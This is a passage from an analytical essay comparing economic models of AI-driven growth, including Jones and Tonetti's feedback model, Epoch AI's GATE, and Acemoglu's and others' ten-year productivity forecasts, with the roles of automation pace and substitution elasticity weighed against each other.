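In the baseline, the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Capital's share of income settles at about 36 per cent, much as in Aghion and colleagues' example of steady automation. Growth can still explode if machines improve fast enough. People would still have some tasks at every moment before output became infinite, so an explosion does not require full automation beforehand.

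### How strong the loop is

A single number, Φ (phi), measures how much a rise in output leads to further output. With simpler symbols than the original, it is

Φ = (p + m · s/(1−s)) / β

Here p and m are the percentage improvements in people and machines from 1 per cent more ideas, and s is capital's long-run share of income.

If machines keep improving at their historical pace, Φ is 0.95, which means that a 1 per cent rise in output pays for more research and machines that eventually raise output per person by another 0.95 per cent. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1, as in the earlier models of feedback. If Φ is below 1, output per person eventually grows at a steady rate of n · Φ/(1−Φ), where n is the population growth rate.

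With a population growing by 1 per cent a year, that steady rate is 19 per cent, though the economy takes a very long time to approach it. The rate is extremely sensitive to the assumptions. It drops to 9 per cent if Φ is 0.9, and to less than 5 per cent if the population grows by only a quarter of 1 per cent a year. Φ passes 1, the threshold for explosive growth, if capital's long-run share of income is just under 38 per cent instead of 36, and the share was already 42 per cent in 2023. The historical case is too close to this threshold to show whether growth would eventually explode.

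### Two speeds, and three sets of numbers

Jones and Tonetti run the model with two rates of machine improvement. In the slower case, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, which is the gap they estimate for US private business since 1950. In the March 2026 draft, growth then rises from 2 per cent to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would be with constant growth.

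At the faster speed, machines throughout the economy improve 9.5 percentage points faster than people, as they do in the computer industry. Φ rises to 2.06, growth nears 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some tasks always need people. The full simulation takes about 40 years to reach infinite income, compared with 23 for a simple equation with the same Φ and starting growth rate, because tasks still done by people slow growth.

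In this case, growth is 4.2 per cent in 2020, much faster than the US economy has sustained since. If AI brings such a break with the past, the dates should be at least six years later, since that much time has already passed.

The numbers have changed between versions.

| Version | σ | Income above trend in 2040 | Income above trend in 2060 | Growth in 2040 if all machines improve like computers |
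|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 draft | 0.5 | 4% | 19% | not given |
| March 2026 draft | 0.3 | 3% | 13% | 9.6% |
| May 2026 slides | 0.2 | 4% | 15% | 13.0% |

The last row comes from a talk by Jones, except for σ, which comes from a later draft that Bayesian Investor quotes and that gives the same 13 per cent. Jones's published article also seems to use σ = 0.2. According to Conversable Economist, the article estimates that GDP would rise by 19 per cent if AI replaced half of all inputs, which matches the static formula's result at that value.

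A lower σ does not necessarily slow the projected growth, because Jones and Tonetti refit the rest of the model to history in each version. In their January draft, the historical case was above the threshold for explosive growth, and by March it was just below. The long-run projection therefore changed completely between drafts, but the estimate for 2040 barely changed.

### Why the paths look alike for decades

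At the slower speed, income follows almost the same path for about 75 years in all three endings. People did 19 per cent of tasks in 2023, and machines did the rest. If machines took over 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, the human share would take more than a century to fall to 3 per cent. Until it gets close to that level, it makes little difference whether the last 3 per cent can ever be automated. Automation speeds up in the simulation, so the paths separate somewhat earlier than this.

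The similarity depends heavily on the choice of 3 per cent. If 15 per cent of tasks always needed people, machines would run out of new tasks to automate in about 14 years at the same pace, and growth would start to slow within the working lives of today's graduates. Jones and Tonetti chose 3 per cent as an illustration, without data, so their result does not show that permanent human tasks are a problem only for the distant future.

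### GATE's much faster growth

In Epoch AI's *GATE*, automation depends on computing power rather than following its historical pace. A planner in the model decides how much of world output to invest in chips and AI research. More computing power lets AI do more kinds of tasks and increases the number of AI workers available for each one. By default, AI can do every task once a training run uses about 60 billion times as much computing power as the largest run at the start of 2025, counting better algorithms as extra computing power.

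*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth in Epoch AI's model can exceed 20 per cent a year when AI has automated only 30 per cent of tasks. Growth above 30 per cent requires AI to do roughly 50 to 70 per cent of them. Under the default settings, world output also grows by 23 per cent in 2027. Potlogea and Ho consider that extremely unlikely, and Empiricrafting's podcast review of the model, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, expresses similar disbelief. With 2027 only weeks away and US productivity growing at about 2 per cent a year, the figure is plainly wrong. Epoch AI describes the results as conditional on the model's assumptions, not as its own forecasts.

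Investment is one reason for the speed. The planner knows how valuable full automation will be, so it would have invested about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, close to a quarter of world output. OpenAI's Stargate project, by comparison, was a $500 billion commitment. In Jones and Tonetti's model, investment in machines and buildings stays at 20 per cent of output, even when much faster growth is coming. Actual investors are between the two, since they respond to expected profits but cannot be sure of them.

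The difference between the models depends more on the pace of automation than on σ. *GATE* sets σ at about 0.61 and starts with 10 per cent of tasks automated. The next table shows how fast output would grow if that share rose to 30 per cent, AI workers were abundant, displaced people moved to the remaining tasks, and other capital kept up.

| σ | If the change takes 3 years | If it takes 15 years |
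|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 24% a year | 4.3% a year |
| 0.3 | 13% a year | 2.4% a year |

The change would take roughly fifteen years at the historical rate of 1.7 per cent of human tasks a year. Halving σ cuts growth by a little under half, while slowing automation to the historical rate cuts it by more than four fifths.

The higher σ is also questionable, because Epoch AI took it from Knoblach and colleagues' range for machines and workers, not for tasks.

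Users of *GATE* can switch on three obstacles: AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors are unsure how much AI will be able to automate, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. Growth is still 12 per cent a year when AI does 40 per cent of tasks. Potlogea and Ho conclude that bottlenecks are weaker than they had expected. But in the model, software can replace people at every task without robots, and none of the three obstacles changes that. The model also leaves out the time firms need to reorganise, which held back both the electric motor and the computer.

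The model also omits some effects that would increase growth. In the model, AI speeds up research on chips and AI software, but not on medicines, materials or anything else. Growth therefore comes from adding AI workers and making them more efficient, not from faster invention in other fields.

### Forecasts for ten years

The economist Daron Acemoglu published the best-known cautious forecast in 2024. *Bridging Distant Ideas* summarises his method as combining task exposure with cost savings. He estimated that AI could affect about 20 per cent of US work, and that firms would find it worthwhile to automate 23 per cent of that within ten years, or 4.6 per cent of the economy. Multiplying this by an average cost saving of about 14 per cent on those tasks gives a rise in total factor productivity of roughly 0.7 per cent over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

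Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of his inputs the same year and estimated 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his figure. The same theory can produce a figure that large with different inputs. If AI could affect half of all work, half of that were worth automating, and the saving were 28 per cent, the same multiplication would give 7 per cent over ten years, or about 0.7 points a year.

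Bottlenecks hardly affect either forecast. When AI makes a small part of the economy slightly cheaper, the gain is close to that part's cost share times the saving, whatever the value of σ. The forecasts differ on how many tasks AI will do and how much it will save on them.

Acemoglu's estimates of how much AI saves and how much work it affects now look too low. He based the savings on two experiments with early AI assistants, one on writing and one on customer support. AI agents now complete software tasks that take a skilled person hours, and at Anthropic, AI leads about a quarter of the company's research work. If AI halved the cost of all cognitive work in ten years, and that work made up a third of the economy, his method would give a productivity gain of about 17 per cent, or 1.5 points a year. Most firms are still far from such savings, but the forecast runs to 2034.

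National statistics cannot yet settle the question. Alex Imas had earlier found no signs of gains from AI, but wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* in March 2026 that a large upward revision to US data was showing some. Economists at the San Francisco Fed have not found strong evidence of a lasting change. The two 2024 forecasts differ by about 0.6 points a year, and productivity growth often varies by more than that from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI.

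Forecasts from official institutions in the following months fell between the two. A table in Cunningham (2025) lists an OECD estimate of 0.25 to 0.6 points a year and a European Central Bank estimate of 0.29.

RAND simulated how growth depends on the range of tasks AI can do, comparing a world where AI only assists people with one where it can replace them completely. Annual GDP growth averages 3.8 percentage points higher in the second world, and the median difference is 2.6 points. The average is probably higher than the median because growth is very fast in a minority of the simulations. RAND treats the results as an upper bound because they assume that advanced AI is safe and that people deploy it successfully.

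The main projections differ in four assumptions.

| Projection | Result | σ | Pace of automation | Range of tasks | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | less than 0.1 points of extra growth a year | hardly matters | a single change over ten years | under 5% of the economy | modest increase |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pace | 2.5% growth by 2075 | 0.3 | 1.7% of human tasks a year at first | 97% to 100% eventually | 20% of output |
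| Jones and Tonetti, computer pace | nearly 10% growth by 2040 | 0.3 | 4% of human tasks a year at first | 97% to 100% eventually | 20% of output |
| *GATE*, default settings | 23% growth in 2027 | 0.61 | depends on computing power | everything, without robots | about 24% of output on AI at first |

### Would AI change the model itself?

Coey objects that Jones and Tonetti's model contains nothing specific to AI. A growth economist of ten years ago would have recognised all its parts, and it assumes that relations found in past data will continue to hold. AI might change those relations, for example by helping scientists combine earlier discoveries and choose better experiments, which would make ideas easier to find.

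The historical case is so close to the threshold that even a small fall in β would matter for the distant future. If β fell from 3 to 2.8, Φ would pass 1. But growth would not become fast just because Φ crossed the threshold. If β fell to 2, Φ would be about 1.4, and the simple equation would still take more than a century to reach infinity from today's growth rate. Ideas that are easier to find would not, on their own, produce the growth that AI optimists expect in the next twenty years.

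Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose number could grow much faster than the human workforce. The model already includes something like them, because machines in it can completely replace people at a task. Digital workers would change the result only if they took over new tasks faster than past machines did, or if firms invested more in them than the model allows.

Coey's objection to the single stock of ideas is more serious. In the model, a better AI algorithm and a better dishwasher add to the same stock, so AI has no special ability to improve itself. Davidson and colleagues separate software and hardware research, but their six-year explosion depends on the assumption that σ is 1. A simulation that combined their separate fields with a low σ would be a much better test than either model. Coey admits that such extensions are far easier to suggest than to build.

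### Does the pace matter more than σ?

Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, more than twice the rate in Jones's fastest scenario. The essay attributes Jones's slow growth almost entirely to his low σ rather than to the rate of automation. That cannot be right, because the two scenarios in the March draft use the same σ and differ only in how fast machines improve. Growth reaches nearly 10 per cent by 2040 in one and is still 2.5 per cent in 2075 in the other.

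The two assumptions can be compared using an approximation from the same draft: Φ ≈ (people's rate of improvement + automation rate / (1−σ)) / growth of total output, where total output grows at 3 per cent.

| Human tasks automated each year | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 4% | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 4.6 |

At σ = 0.3, raising the automation rate from 1.7 to 4 per cent strengthens the loop as much as raising σ to 0.7 would. A σ that high is hard to reconcile with growth accounting for the period since 1950. Faster automation is therefore the more plausible route to rapid growth, and the essay rightly focuses on it, though it misjudges the role of σ.

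However, the earlier formula for steady automation implies that growth of 30 per cent a year at σ = 0.2 requires machines to take over almost a fifth of the remaining human tasks every year, about ten times the historical rate.

Bayesian Investor replies that the historical rate is a poor guide because Jones's data end between 2017 and 2023, before general-purpose AI had much effect. The objection is fair, and nobody has measured how fast machines have taken over tasks across the economy since then. Some purely cognitive work may already be changing at roughly the required pace.

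Physical work would have to change almost as fast. The essay forecasts general-purpose robots by about 2030, on the grounds that their software can now learn much as people do and that the remaining work is mostly ordinary hardware engineering and more training. Jones points instead to self-driving cars. Driverless vehicles completed a desert race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in 2005, but more than twenty years later people still do most of the world's driving. Cars are a hard case, because a mistake can kill someone and every city is different. Warehouse robots face fewer of these problems, but a robot that rewires old buildings would face most of them.
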